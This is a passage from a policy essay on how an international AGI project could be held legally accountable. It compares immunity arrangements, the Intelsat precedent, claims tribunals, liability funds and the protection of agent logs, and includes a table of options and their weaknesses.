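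The Institut Laue-Langevin has operated without immunity for more than half a century, which is good evidence that international research does not always need it. But most of these laboratories' partners are European countries that trust French and German courts. Russia was one of European XFEL's largest funders, but the laboratory suspended cooperation with Russian institutions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, while Russia stayed in ITER. The different legal forms probably explain only part of this difference, but China would probably notice it.

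Founding an organisation under national law does not guarantee people access to the courts either. The Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, is a Swiss foundation, but states have given it immunities usually reserved for intergovernmental organisations. The founders of an AGI company would have to rule out such immunities explicitly.

Intelsat went in the opposite direction, from treaty organisation to company. Forethought argued in 2025 that Intelsat is a useful model for AGI because communications satellites, like AGI, were commercially and strategically important. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, a year after its founding, and had global coverage by 1969. The United States gained influence in developing countries, while its allies got access to the technology and a say in decisions.

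The United States began with about 60% of the votes in Intelsat. Its share could not fall below 50.5% under the first agreement, but important decisions also needed votes from other members. New agreements in 1973 capped its share at 40%. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after competition from other satellites and fibre-optic cables weakened the case for a public system. When the company could not pay its debts in 2020, it went through an ordinary American bankruptcy court, whereas the Tin Council's creditors had no comparable procedure.

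Intelsat began under an interim agreement and later adopted a permanent one. Forethought proposes the same for an AGI project, with the permanent treaty to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The project's immunity could expire on that date unless the members renewed it, which would give them a chance to ask for better remedies. But they might depend too much on an AGI monopoly to insist on new terms, whereas Intelsat's members could eventually buy services elsewhere.

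### The options compared

| Gap | Option | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside can stop a dangerous test | Obey named safety laws | ITER | The host could misuse its power |
| Victims cannot sue | Exceptions for certain claims | World Bank, Inmarsat, CERN's vehicle accidents | Judges may read them narrowly or demand secret files |
| No independent decision on compensation | Tribunal with insurance or a fund | Oil pollution funds, Iran–United States tribunal | The money may run out after a disaster |
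| Members owe nothing | Joint liability without fault | Space Liability Convention | Governments may refuse to sign |
| Outsiders cannot find out what happened | Independent complaints body | Inspection Panel, CAO | The council can overrule it |
| The project decides on its own waiver | Outside judges | EU Court of Justice | Members must agree on the judges |
| Staff have weak protection | Hearings and reports to outside inspectors | United Nations | Subtle retaliation is hard to prove |
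| Immunity itself | A company under national law | European XFEL, Institut Laue-Langevin | The host's courts have the most power |

### Lawsuits, leaks and reluctant governments

Opponents could use any of the legal remedies to harass the project. A rival government might finance thousands of weak claims to keep the project's engineers busy. A single tribunal can handle this better than courts in many countries, because it can reject hopeless claims early and make persistent abusers pay the costs.

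A tribunal outside the host country would limit the host's influence, as would having outside judges decide whether to waive immunity. Setting up the project as a company under national law would protect it least from the host. A clause requiring the project to follow named safety laws of the host would also give the host considerable power. The clause could let the project take a dispute with the regulator to arbitration, but the regulator's order should stay in force in the meantime, because an unsafe test can do damage before the arbitrators meet.

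Leaks are a harder problem, because a claimant might need the agents' logs to prove her case, and the logs might show how to build a dangerous system. Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025), in *Inviolability in the digital era*, describe an agreement between the International Committee of the Red Cross and Luxembourg that specifically protects the Committee's data and computers, including those in rented commercial data centres. An AGI project could have the same protection from searches and still have to answer claims before a tribunal.

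Experts with security clearance could inspect the logs at the project's site and answer the tribunal's questions without copying anything. If the project refused them entry, the tribunal could assume that the logs supported the claimant. A reader of the Forethought paper on Intelsat doubts that a multilateral project could stop its technology from spreading. If that reader is right, a few experts would add little to the risk from the thousands of people already inside.

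The most serious objection is probably that members would be reluctant to accept liability. A fund with a fixed limit would partly address this, because each government would know the most it could lose. If members paid into a USD 10 billion fund in proportion to their equity under Forethought's plan, the United States would owe USD 5.2 billion.

For larger disasters, the treaty could require each member to pay a fixed share of a second fund. No member would be liable for another's share. Several European governments have accepted a similar arrangement for nuclear power. Under the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963, if an accident in one of their countries exhausts the money available there, they all contribute according to a formula, up to a limit.
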